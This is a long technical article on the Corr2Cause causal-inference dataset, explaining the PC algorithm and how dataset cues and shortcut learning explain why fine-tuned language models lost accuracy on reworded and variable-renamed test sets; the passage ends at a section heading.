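# Shortcut learning when language models are fine-tuned to infer causation from correlation

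## The task and how its correct answers are computed

Corr2Cause is a dataset of short logic problems in English about cause and effect. Each item states which variables in a small system correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim about two of them, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) to test whether language models can infer causation from formal rules alone, where knowledge of the world doesn't help. The best model they fine-tuned on it scored about 95 out of 100 on new items of the same kind, but scores fell steeply when they reworded the claims or renamed the variables. This kind of failure is usually called shortcut learning, which means that the model has learned surface patterns that tend to go with the right answer instead of the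 method that produces it. Judging whether that diagnosis fits requires knowing roughly what that method is.

One of the shortest items with a "yes" answer concerns a closed system of three variables, A, B and C. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. The question is whether A directly causes C. It does, though the argument takes a page or two to set out. Renaming A, B and C to Z, Y and X doesn't change the answer, because the letters are arbitrary. Replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects" doesn't change it either.

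The list of correlations and independences is the item's *premise*, and the causal claim is its *hypothesis*. A hypothesis is *valid* if it must be true whenever the premise is.

### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so it is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. If following one or more arrows leads from A to B, A is an ancestor of B and B is a descendant of A.

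A variable Z is a *confounder* of X and Y if it causes both of them, a *mediator* if one of them causes Z and Z causes the other, and a *collider* if both of them cause Z. Confounders and mediators make X and Y correlate. For example, hot weather is a confounder that raises both ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance. The two are therefore correlated, but the correlation disappears among days with the same temperature.

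Colliders work the other way round, because looking only at cases with a given value of a common effect creates a dependence between its causes. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults in a car, and either one stops it from starting. Among cars that won't start, an empty tank is more likely when the battery is fine than when it is flat.

*D-separation* extends these observations to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, give the definition in a convenient form. A set of variables S blocks a path if at least one of these holds somewhere along it:

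- the path runs through a variable M as → M → or as ← M →, and M is in S;
- two arrows of the path meet at M, as → M ←, and neither M nor any descendant of M is in S.

S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. The graph then implies that X and Y are independent given S, written X ⫫ Y | S. When S is empty, this means X and Y are unconditionally independent.

The Corr2Cause task goes from independences back to graphs. This requires a further assumption, called *faithfulness*, that the variables have exactly the independences the graph implies. For example, a drug might raise blood pressure directly and lower it by the same amount through weight loss. The drug and blood pressure would then look independent even though an arrow connects them in the graph. Faithfulness rules out such exact cancellations. The premise also describes the system as closed, meaning that no unlisted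 variable affects the listed ones.

Even with both assumptions, the independences are often consistent with more than one graph. If two correlated variables, A and B, are the only ones in the system, either A causes B or B causes A. The data look the same in both cases, so "A directly causes B" is invalid. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn some items into everyday stories, and in its story for this item, hot weather explains the link between ice cream sales and pool attendance. That explanation isn't available in a closed system, where the claim is invalid only because B might cause A instead.

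All the graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. There is a simple test for membership. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same colliders between variables that no arrow joins directly. (The literature calls the undirected version of a graph its skeleton, and a collider of this kind a v-structure.)

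The rule for correct answers follows from this. If s is the premise, h the hypothesis and M(s) the equivalence class that fits the premise, then

valid(s, h) = 1 if h is true in every graph in M(s), and 0 otherwise.

So a hypothesis is "invalid" if it is false in every graph that fits the premise, or true in some and false in others. The code repository that Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) released with the conference version of their paper includes a three-label variant of the data, which labels the first case "contradiction" and the second "neutral". The main dataset labels both "no". A model that checks the hypothesis against only one graph that fits the premise can therefore answer "yes" wrongly, because the hypothesis may be false in another.

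### From independences back to arrows

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, recovers as much of the graph as the independences determine. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) explain it with a four-variable example in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, and the same example serves here. The true graph, which the solver does not see, is A → C ← B with a further arrow C → D. The premise gives three independences that matter:

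A ⫫ B,  A ⫫ D | C,  B ⫫ D | C.

The algorithm starts by drawing an undirected edge between every pair of variables, which gives six edges for four variables. It then deletes the edge between any two variables that are independent, either unconditionally or given some set of the other variables. It deletes A–B because A and B are unconditionally independent, and A–D and B–D because each pair is independent given C. The edges A–C, B–C and C–D remain.

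The algorithm next identifies colliders. It finds each pair of variables that share a neighbour but have no edge between them, and checks whether the shared neighbour belongs to the set that separated them. A and B share the neighbour C, which was not needed to separate them. If C were a mediator or a confounder between A and B, they would correlate, but they don't. Both must therefore cause C, so the edges become A → C ← B. A and D also share the neighbour C, but C separates them, so it cannot be a collider between them. The same is true of B and D.

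The edge C–D has no direction yet. If it ran from D to C, then A and D would both point into C with no edge between them, forming the collider that the previous step excluded. So the edge must run from C to D. This inference uses Meek's rules, a small set of patterns for directing the remaining edges without creating a cycle or a new collider. The algorithm applies these rules until nothing more changes.

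In this example every edge has a direction, so the equivalence class contains a single graph. The hypothesis "C directly causes D" is therefore valid. Corr2Cause has 36 distinct hypotheses for a system of four variables, and six of them are valid here: the three direct effects, the indirect effects of A and B on D, and the claim that A and B have a common effect.

Now take B away. What remains is a system of A, C and D in which all three pairs correlate and A ⫫ D | C. The algorithm deletes the edge A–D and keeps A–C and C–D. C separates A from D, so it is not a collider, and there the reasoning stops. Three graphs fit:

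A → C → D,  A ← C ← D,  A ← C → D.

"C directly causes D" is true in the first and third graphs but false in the second, so it is invalid. None of the 18 hypotheses about this system is valid. "A causes something else which causes D" holds only in the first graph, and "A and D have a common cause" holds only in the third.

The comparison shows that the sentences about the two variables in question may not be enough to find the correct answer. C and D correlate in both systems, and conditioning on other variables doesn't make them independent in either. The independence of a different pair, A and B, determines the direction of the arrow between C and D.

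This dependence extends further in longer items. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the test set with five variables, A to E, and the hypothesis that A and C have a common effect. (A CPDAG, or completed partially directed acyclic graph, is the output of the PC algorithm. It has arrows where the direction is the same in every graph in the class, and plain edges elsewhere.) The independences rule out four of the ten possible edges: A–B, B–D, C–E and D–E. A and B are unconditionally independent, and both have edges to C and to E, which gives two colliders, A → C ← B and A → E ← B.

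From there the answer takes two more steps. B points into C and has no edge to D, so C must point to D; otherwise B and D would collide at C. The remaining undirected edge, between A and D, must run from A to D, because the other direction would create the cycle A → C → D → A. Both A and C now point into D, so the hypothesis is valid. No independence in the premise directly identifies D as a common effect of A and C, since A and C share an edge and no set of variables separates them. The collider can be found only by orienting the other edges first, and one wrong edge early in that process would cause it to be missed.

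### How Jin and colleagues built the dataset

Jin and colleagues generated the graphs first and derived the text and the answers from them, so no one had to solve the problems by hand. For each number of variables N from two to six, they put the variables in a fixed order and allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, which makes cycles impossible. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible arrows, each present or absent, so six variables give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Many of these are the same graph with the variables in different positions, and removing the duplicates left 5,984.

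A program then found every d-separation in each graph and grouped graphs with the same independences into equivalence classes. Each class supplied one premise, which was combined with six types of hypothesis about each pair of variables. The program checked each hypothesis against the graphs in the class.

| Variables | Distinct graphs | Equivalence classes | Hypotheses per class | Items (version 2) | Valid (%) |
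|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 90 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 36 | 720 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 302 | 142 | 60 | 8,520 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 5,984 | 2,207 | 90 | 198,630 | 18.85 |
| Total | 6,325 | 2,376 | | 207,972 | 18.57 |

Each class has 3N(N − 1) hypotheses, six for each pair of variables. Multiplying that by the number of classes in each row and adding the results gives the 207,972 items exactly.

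Jin and colleagues count A → C → D and its mirror image as one graph, because renaming the variables turns one into the other, so their reported average of 2.66 graphs per class is lower than the number of alternatives a solver has to consider. The answers seem correct when all the alternatives are considered, at least in the systems small enough to check by hand. With two variables, no statement is valid, which is correct. With three variables, three of the 90 items (3.33%) are valid, and these are the three true statements about the collider A → C ← B: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect. The opening example of this section is one of them.

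For larger systems, most but not all of the official labels are correct. The checking program in *CaDO* (2026), a framework for repairing causal datasets, reproduces 97.1% of the development and test labels. The other 2.9% do not follow from their premises.

The hypotheses come from six fixed sentence patterns, or *templates*, into which the program inserts the variable names.

| Relation of the first variable to the second | Template, filled in for A and B |
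|---|---|
| Parent | A directly causes B. |
| Ancestor, but not parent | A causes something else which causes B. |
| Child | B directly causes A. |
| Descendant, but not child | B is a cause for A, but not a direct one. |
| They share a child | There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of A and B. |
| They share a parent | There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of A and B. |

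The ancestor relation in these templates excludes parents. In the five-variable item above, the claim that A is an ancestor of D is invalid because A has a direct arrow to D, even though A also causes C, which causes D, and so fits the plain English wording of the claim. The word "collider" also has a wider meaning in the hypotheses than in the second stage of the PC algorithm, where it applies only if the two causes have no edge between them. A hypothesis about a common effect is true whether or not its causes are connected.

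The premises are worded a bit differently from how Jin and colleagues describe them. According to their paper, the text includes "A correlates with B" only when no set of other variables separates A from B. The "correlates" sentences would then list the edges of the graph, and the first stage of the PC algorithm would only require copying them. Sun and colleagues, who worked with the released items, say the premise lists marginal dependencies, meaning pairs that are dependent when nothing else is held fixed. On that reading, A correlates with D in the four-variable example even though no arrow joins them, and a later sentence states that A and D are independent given C. The solver has to use that later sentence to rule out an edge between A and D.

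A released premise names the variables of the closed system, lists the correlations one sentence at a time, and then introduces the independences with "However". It lists every set that separates a pair, although the algorithm needs only one. For example, a five-variable item in *CausalEval* (2024) lists C and E as independent given A and B, and again given A, B and D. Written this way, the four-variable example would need five independence sentences, although three are enough to solve it. Whatever the premise does not list as independent counts as dependent. This repetition makes premises long. A six-variable premise averages about 435 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while a hypothesis averages about 11.

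The dataset has two versions. Version 1 had 415,944 items, twice as many as version 2, because it included each pair of variables in both orders. For example, "A directly causes B" appeared twice in identical wording, once as a claim that A is a parent of B and once as a claim that B is a child of A. Some of these duplicates were in different splits of the data. Version 2 keeps one copy of each. Jin and colleagues expected this to change the results very little and kept the scores they had already published, so the fine-tuning scores in their paper are for version 1.

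That version has 411,452 training items, 2,246 development items for choosing settings, and 2,246 test items. To cover graphs of every size in the test set, the authors limited its largest groups to 1,000 items each and reserved all the two- and three-variable items for development and testing. Six-variable items therefore make up 96% of the training data but fewer than half of the test items, and the test set contains 102 items from systems smaller than any in training. It is still an *in-distribution test* in the usual sense, since the same program generated all the items from the same templates, but valid hypotheses are somewhat rarer in the test set, at 15.23% against 18.57% overall.

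### What the scores mean

Because so few hypotheses are valid, accuracy is a poor guide. A program that ignores the question and always answers "no" is right on 84.77% of the version 1 test set. Jin and colleagues therefore use F1 as their main score, which looks only at how well a model finds the valid items. It combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of valid items to which the model answers "yes":

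F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Papers usually multiply it by 100. A model that always answers "no" finds no valid items and scores zero.

A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 26.4 (2 × 0.1523 / 1.1523), because its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of valid items, 15.23%. Among the models tested without training on the task, GPT-3 Curie has a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 15.23%, so it must have answered "yes" every time. GPT-3 Ada's zero F1 and 84.77% accuracy match the strategy of always answering "no". An F1 in the high twenties is therefore no evidence of causal reasoning, even though it is above all the random baselines in the paper.

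Jin and colleagues describe their "random (uniform)" baseline as choosing each answer half the time, and report an F1 of 20.38 for it. A fair coin would find about half of the valid items and score around 23. Their baseline found 31.29%, close to the third expected from guessing among three labels and counting one of them as "yes". Perhaps it was left over from the version of the data with three labels. The more useful floor is 26.4, since a model can reach it without reading anything.

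In papers that use version 2, always giving the same answer produces slightly different scores. According to Sun and colleagues, the version 2 test set has 1,162 items, of which 180 are valid. Always answering "no" therefore gives an accuracy of 84.5%, and always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 26.8. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the two altered test sets, one with reworded hypotheses and one with renamed variables, still have 2,246 items each, so a comparison between the original and altered tests may involve different numbers of questions.

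### Fine-tuning and shortcuts

*Pretraining* trains a language model on a large, general body of text, and *fine-tuning* trains it further on examples of one task. For Corr2Cause, Jin and colleagues showed each model a premise and a hypothesis with the correct answer, and adjusted the model's internal weights to make that answer more likely. Training usually took around ten passes through the data. The examples contained no graphs or reasoning steps, so this *label-only fine-tuning* did not show the models how to get from the text to the answer.

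The PC algorithm is one way to get the right answers, but training rewards any rule that produces them on the training items, including one that relies on *cues*, surface features of the text that happen to be associated with the answer. Suppose that hypotheses with a certain phrase were nearly always invalid. A model could then be right most of the time by answering "no" whenever the phrase appeared, without using the premise.

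A decision rule of this kind is a *shortcut*. The usual definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), which applies the term to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows in pastures but misses them on a beach because it relied on the grass. Since a shortcut works well on the data it was learned from, an in-distribution test cannot distinguish it from the intended method, however many items the test has.

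Corr2Cause makes it unusually easy to test whether a model's answers change when the correct answer does not. Changing the letters that name the variables, or the sentence pattern, never changes the correct answer, because no step of the PC algorithm depends on either. In photographs, it can be hard to change the background without changing anything else. A model that carried out the algorithm and could read the new letters and phrases would give the same answer to both versions of an item. Unchanged answers are less informative, because the model may still rely on a shortcut based on something the change doesn't affect, such as the number of independence sentences in the premise.

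## Fine-tuned models before and after rewording and renaming

In 2023, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned seventeen then-current models on Corr2Cause and scored each one on the original test set. They then scored the same models, without further training, on two altered copies of the test set, one with reworded hypotheses (the *rewording test*) and one with renamed variables (the *renaming test*). The models scored far higher on the original test set than any model had without fine-tuning, but all of them scored lower on both copies.

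### The models and their training

Four of the seventeen are GPT-3 models, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest, which Jin and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service with its default settings. Five, including GPT2-Large, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B, are open models that generate text one token at a time, as GPT-3 does. Another four are the Base and Large sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, which are older, smaller models that read a whole text at once and sort it into a category.

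The other four are BERT and RoBERTa models that had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They learned this from MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in ordinary English. For example, "some guys are playing football" follows from "a group of boys are playing football." The Corr2Cause task has the same form, but the inference is much longer.

Jin and colleagues trained the BERT and RoBERTa models on 411,452 items in batches of eight, so ten passes come to roughly 514,000 weight updates. They used the development set to choose the learning rate and the strength of dropout and weight decay, two standard safeguards against overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the weights small. However, the same program and templates produced both the training and development items, so this choice could only favour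 settings that worked well on familiar text.

None of the test items occurred in the training set. Jin and colleagues removed the duplicates for version 2. If an item appeared in more than one set, they dropped it from the development set only. This left 205,734 training, 1,076 development and 1,162 test items, which add up to exactly the number of distinct items, 207,972. The sum would be higher if the training and test sets shared any items.

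Jin and colleagues drew the test items at random from the pool instead of setting whole premises aside. Each six-variable premise comes with 90 distinct hypotheses, and 99.5% of the six-variable items went into training. Practically every six-variable premise in the test set must therefore also occur in the training set, word for word, with other hypotheses attached. The same is true for four and five variables, where 80% and 88% of the items went into training. So in the original test, most items pair a new hypothesis with a premise from the training set, and a model could answer some of them by remembering facts about each premise.

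### How the two altered test sets differ from the original

For the rewording test, Jin and colleagues left the premises alone and replaced each hypothesis template with a paraphrase.

| Relation of A to B | Original hypothesis | Reworded hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | A directly causes B. | A directly affects B. |
| Ancestor, but not parent | A causes something else which causes B. | A influences B through some mediator(s). |
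| Child | B directly causes A. | B directly affects A. |
| Descendant, but not child | B is a cause for A, but not a direct one. | B influences A through some mediator(s). |
| They share a child | There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of A and B. | A and B together cause some other variable(s). |
| They share a parent | There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of A and B. | Some variable(s) cause(s) both A and B. |

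The paraphrase in the fourth row isn't quite equivalent to the original because it drops the words "but not a direct one". In the five-variable example of the previous section, A causes D both directly and through C, so the original claim is false. The paraphrased claim that A influences D through some mediator is true in plain English, but the official answer is still "no", so a model that read it literally would be marked wrong.

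This slip can't account for much of the drop. It only matters when one variable causes the other both directly and indirectly in every graph that fits the premise, which means a claim of direct cause would also be valid. About 16% of the direct-cause claims in the test set are valid. If the same rate holds for the 750 claims about indirect causes, at most about 120 of them can be misleading in this way. If the best model had wrongly accepted all 120 and answered everything else as before, it would still have scored about 81, whereas its actual score after rewording was 55.

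For the renaming test, Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet in the whole item, premise included:

A → Z, B → Y, C → X, D → W, E → V, F → U.

In the renamed version of the three-variable example that opened the previous section, Z correlates with X and Y correlates with X, but Z is independent of Y, and the question is whether Z directly causes X. The order of the sentences stays the same. None of the six new letters is used as a variable name in the training data, and the entire dataset uses only 65 distinct tokens. Renaming changes both the letters themselves and the alphabetical order of the list of variables, which is now reversed.

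Renaming changes much more of the text than rewording does. Rewording changes one sentence of about 11 tokens and leaves intact a premise that probably appeared in the training data. Renaming puts unfamiliar letters throughout the premise, which can be more than 400 tokens long, so no premise keeps the form used in training.

Jin and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and change only its input, a set-up they describe as common in research on adversarial attacks. Many such attacks search for wording that fools a particular model, but the rewording and renaming used here are the same for every model, and neither is a worst case. A count of short phrases in the dataset had shown that certain wordings and letters go with certain answers, and Jin and colleagues designed the tests to break those associations.

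### The scores

The table gives F1 on the three tests for fourteen of the seventeen models.

| Fine-tuned model | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 79.85 | 61.73 | 41.57 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 78.19 | 62.34 | 43.28 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 81.23 | 64.93 | 45.32 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
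| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |
| BERT-Large | 85.26 | 63.64 | 38.54 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.60 | 65.58 | 53.12 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.10 | 65.05 | 60.20 |
| BERT-Base MNLI | 89.88 | 65.56 | 31.50 |
| BERT-Large MNLI | 90.19 | 67.24 | 52.04 |
| RoBERTa-Base MNLI | 94.27 | 57.42 | 62.83 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |

Without training on the task, the best model on the original test set was BART MNLI, with an F1 of 33.38. GPT-4 scored 29.08. Fine-tuning therefore made an enormous difference on the original items, and part of the gain survived. All fourteen models scored above 50 on the rewording test. On the renaming test the range is much wider, and two models, BERT-Base MNLI and GPT2-Large, ended up slightly below the score that BART MNLI got on the original items with no training on them at all. (The comparison is a little loose, since the untrained models did not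 take the altered tests.)

The largest drops that Jin and colleagues mention in their text are 39.29 points for rewording and 58.38 for renaming, but in their full results LLaMA2-7B lost 40.68 points after rewording and GPT2-Large lost 62.30 after renaming. BERT-Base lost only about 8 points after rewording, but it had the lowest original score of the fourteen models.

The two tests rank the models very differently. RoBERTa-Large MNLI has the best score after renaming but the second-worst after rewording. BERT-Base MNLI has the third-best score after rewording and the worst after renaming. Whatever makes a model robust to one change does little for the other, so a single measure of robustness would be misleading for these models.

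High scores on the original test did not predict high scores on the rewording test either. The four models that scored above 92 on the original items (GPT2-Large, LLaMA2-7B and the two RoBERTa models with MNLI training) had the four lowest scores after rewording. All four scored below 58, while the other ten scored above 61.

MNLI training gives a model practice at judging whether one English sentence follows from another. It raised RoBERTa-Large's score from 89.10 to 94.74 on the original items and from 60.20 to 67.87 on the renamed ones, but lowered it from 65.05 to 55.45 on the reworded ones. On the reworded items, where such practice might be expected to help most, both BERT models gained about four points but both RoBERTa models did worse.

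Greater size gave little protection against rewording or renaming. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, with about 355 million parameters (the network's adjustable weights), scored 67.87 after renaming. LLaMA2-7B, which is about twenty times as large, scored 49.47, and GPT-3 Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, scored 46.96. These models also differ in design, pretraining and how much control Jin and colleagues had over the fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that size hurts. Within each family, the larger model always did better on the renaming test, though sometimes only slightly. Davinci scored about five points higher than Ada but still lost 39 points when the letters changed. On the rewording test, size made hardly any difference within families.

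Differences of three or four points between models in the table may be noise, but drops of twenty to sixty points are not. Each model has only one score per test, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The test set has 342 valid items, so a recall of about 60% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points if the items were independent. The true standard error is larger because they aren't independent. Removing duplicates cut the test set from 2,246 items to 1,162, which means that it contained 1,084 pairs of equivalent items and only 78 unpaired items.

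### Which answers changed after renaming

Jin and colleagues break down the renaming result by type of causal relation for their best model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI. They report only percentages, but the test set is small enough to recover the counts. For example, on claims that one variable is an indirect effect of the other, recall after renaming was 17.86%, precision 83.33% and accuracy 93.60%. These figures fit a set of 375 claims, 28 of them valid, in which the model answered "yes" six times and was correct in five of them (5/28 = 17.86%, 5/6 = 83.33% and 351/375 = 93.60%).

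The same method works for the other relations, apart from discrepancies of 0.04 points in the common-effect figures. All the counts in the next table are derived this way, but the F1 scores are as published.

| Relation | Items | Valid | Valid items found: original | Renamed | Wrong "yes": original | Renamed | F1: original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 375 | 65 | 63 | 46 | 3 | 12 | 96.18 | 74.80 |
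| Ancestor, not parent | 375 | 33 | 31 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 93.94 | 45.45 |
| Child | 375 | 58 | 56 | 40 | 3 | 11 | 95.73 | 73.39 |
| Descendant, not child | 375 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 96.55 | 29.41 |
| They share a child | 373 | 121 | 118 | 81 | 17 | 27 | 92.19 | 70.70 |
| They share a parent | 373 | 37 | 37 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 98.67 | 70.42 |
| All | 2,246 | 342 | 333 | 207 | 28 | 61 | 94.74 | 67.87 |

The totals make it possible to work out the overall rates after renaming, which the paper leaves out. The model answered "yes" 268 times (207 + 61), so:

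precision = 207 / 268 = 77.2%

recall = 207 / 342 = 60.5%

accuracy = (2,246 − 135 − 61) / 2,246 = 91.3%

The 135 in the last line are the valid items the model missed. These counts give an F1 of 2 × 207 / (342 + 268) = 67.87%, which matches the published score.

After renaming, accuracy fell by only seven points, from 98.35% to 91.3%, while F1 fell by almost 27, because the model still rejected nearly all the invalid claims but missed many more of the valid ones. It wrongly accepted 3.2% of invalid claims, compared with 1.5% before. Of its 196 errors after renaming, 135 (69%) were "no" answers to valid claims. On the original items, most errors were wrong "yes" answers, with 28 of these and 9 wrong "no" answers.

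A model that outputs "yes" for 60.5% of valid claims and 3.2% of invalid ones still does much better than guessing. Some of the loss might come from a general shift towards "no", which would lower recall even if the model could still tell valid claims from invalid ones quite well. Jin and colleagues report only final answers, so their scores can't separate this shift from a weaker ability to tell the claims apart.

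The model's loss is spread across all six relations, though F1 fell most steeply for claims about indirect causes, to 45.45 for ancestors and 29.41 for descendants. It stayed above 70 for the other relations. Jin and colleagues call the two indirect relations the main source of the loss, which is right if one compares F1 scores by relation. But these relations have only 61 valid items between them and account for 42 of the 159 additional errors after renaming, whereas claims about a common effect alone account for 47. Leaving out the indirect claims raises the model's F1 after renaming only from 67.9 to 72.2.

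The exact scores for indirect causes are also sensitive to a few answers, because they rest on only 33 and 28 valid items. Two more correct "yes" answers would have raised the descendant score from 29 to 39. Many of the 61 items probably also state the same claim in two forms, since "A causes something else which causes B" and "A is a cause for B, but not a direct one" have the same official answer. Even so, the model found 59 of the 61 before renaming and only 15 after, a drop too large to attribute to chance. It answered "yes" to such claims 63 times on the original items and 17 times on the renamed ones.

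The counts also give a baseline for the weakest models. Of the 373 claims about a common effect, 121 are valid, a far higher rate than for the other claims. A rule that ignores the premise and answers "yes" to all claims about a common effect and "no" to everything else would have an F1 of about 34. GPT2-Large and BERT-Base MNLI scored lower than that after renaming, so their scores on that test don't show that they used the premise at all. RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored 67.87, well above the rule's F1.

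There is no similar breakdown for the rewording test, where this model did worse, with an F1 of 55.45. The model could have got that score by finding all 342 valid items and wrongly accepting about 550 others, or by finding only 38% of the valid items and wrongly accepting no others. Its actual results presumably lie between these extremes. The published figures don't show whether rewording also pushed the model towards "no".

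### Later work with newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Jin's doctoral thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024), reprints the original results without adding models. Sgouritsa and colleagues cite the drops as showing that the models had not robustly learned the skill, but they did not fine-tune any models themselves.

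The closest thing to a follow-up is Roy and Parbhoo's *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). For the original dataset, they quote LLaMA-7B's 2023 score of about 92 instead of training the model again. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 1.3 million items about larger systems, with 7 to 24 variables. But every item in their test set for those systems is invalid, so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score. The test therefore could not have detected the main failure that renaming caused in 2023, which was missing valid claims.

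Other researchers have fine-tuned newer models on different causal material and used Corr2Cause only as a test. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of basic causal rules, and *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on 66,603 generated questions. Neither group trained on Corr2Cause items, so their results don't show whether a newer model would learn the same shortcuts from them. The numbers in this section describe models from 2023 and earlier, trained on answers alone.

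Sun and colleagues reused the two altered test sets on models that had no training on the task. Qwen3.5-27B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, had an F1 on both within three points of its score on the original set. The renamed and reworded questions are about as easy as the originals for a model that works them out from the text, so defective questions can't explain the 2023 drops.

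## Cues in the dataset that predict the answer

A program wrote the Corr2Cause questions, which rules out cues from the habits of human question writers, but other features of the text can still predict the answers. Some follow from the mathematics of causal graphs, because independences settle certain kinds of claim more often than others, and some are accidents of how the program worked. Jin and colleagues report one search for such cues, in which they counted short phrases. Their tables and description of the program suggest a stronger cue, the alphabetical order of the variables.

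### Phrases and types of claim

For every run of up to four words, Jin and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each answer. PMI compares how often an answer accompanies a phrase with how often that answer occurs overall:

PMI(phrase, answer) = log [ P(answer | phrase) / P(answer) ].

A phrase's value for an answer is positive if the phrase makes that answer more likely and negative if less likely. Phrases are ranked by the gap between their values for the two answers. These are six of the top ten phrases.

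| Phrase | PMI with "invalid" | PMI with "valid" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cause | 1.69 | −1.03 | 2.72 |
| a cause for | 1.66 | −0.98 | 2.65 |
| A causes something | 1.62 | −0.93 | 2.55 |
| a direct one | 1.59 | −0.89 | 2.48 |
| for D but | 1.58 | −0.88 | 2.46 |
| for E but | 1.58 | −0.87 | 2.46 |

All ten phrases favour "invalid", and all ten come from the two templates for indirect causes.

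The values can't be ordinary PMI. Since 81.43% of all items are invalid, a phrase that occurred only in invalid items would have a PMI of log₂(1/0.8143), or 0.30, with that answer. The printed values are more than five times as high. The ranking is also doubtful, because "a cause", "a cause for" and "a direct one" have different scores. All three come from the template "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one", and each occurs once whenever the program uses it, so their scores should be identical.

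The counts by relation in the previous section are a more reliable measure. Of the 375 test claims that use that template, 28 (7.5%) are valid, compared with 15.2% of all test claims. Claims with the phrase "a cause for" are therefore about half as likely to be valid as test claims overall. The association is real but helps little in predicting the answer, because "no" is already the better guess without it.

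Claims about a common effect are the most often valid, at 32.4%, because there are only half as many of them as claims of direct cause. If the independences show that three variables all cause a fourth, then three claims of direct cause are valid, and so are three claims of a common effect, one for each pair of causes. The valid share is therefore twice as high for common effects. Claims about an indirect cause are the least often valid, at 8.1%, because they need at least two arrows in a row and no direct arrow between the two variables.

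Every type of claim is valid less than half the time, so a model that recognised only the type of claim and maximised its accuracy would answer "no" to everything and have an F1 of zero. Training may have changed this by giving valid claims more weight. The example command that Jin and colleagues released for training RoBERTa-Large MNLI sets the class weights to "automatic". If this means, as it usually does, that rarer answers count for more, one valid training item weighs as much as 4.4 invalid ones. The best guess is then "yes" for any type of claim that is valid more than about 18.6% of the time, which includes claims about a common effect. But accepting all of those and nothing else gives an F1 of only 34, so the type of claim can't explain scores near 95.

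Researchers usually measure such cues by hiding the premise and training a model on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) for SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets of English sentence pairs. A simple text classifier chose the correct label out of three about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MNLI, compared with about a third for random guessing. The cues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For example, they often added a negation to create a contradiction.

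Jin and colleagues report no hypothesis-only baseline for Corr2Cause. Running one would only require deleting the premises and repeating the fine-tuning, and it would show directly how well a model can predict the answers from the hypotheses alone.

### The number of variables

The share of valid claims rises with the number of variables, from zero for two to 18.85% for six. The direction of an arrow can be inferred from independences only through colliders, and small systems have few of them.

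The four-variable systems are few enough to work through by hand. Ten of the 20 equivalence classes have no collider between unconnected variables, and none of their claims is valid. The other ten have 54 valid claims: 30 about direct causes, 4 about indirect causes, 17 about common effects and 3 about common causes. This is 7.50% of the 720 claims, exactly the published figure, which is some evidence that the official answers are correct for systems of this size.

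The number of variables alone is a weak cue, since "no" is the more likely answer even with six variables. But it explains why valid claims are rarer in the test set than in the whole dataset. Applying the published share of valid claims at each size to the test set's mix of sizes gives 14.8% valid claims, close to the actual 15.2%.

The same training command also limits the input to 512 tokens, the most that BERT and RoBERTa can read. Six-variable premises average about 435 tokens, but the longest in a public copy of the data runs to some 9,000 characters, or more than 2,000 tokens. If the script cuts off the end of a long premise, as such scripts commonly do, the model never receives some of the independences, because they come last. It is unclear from the published figures how many test items this affected.

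### Whether test premises also occur in training

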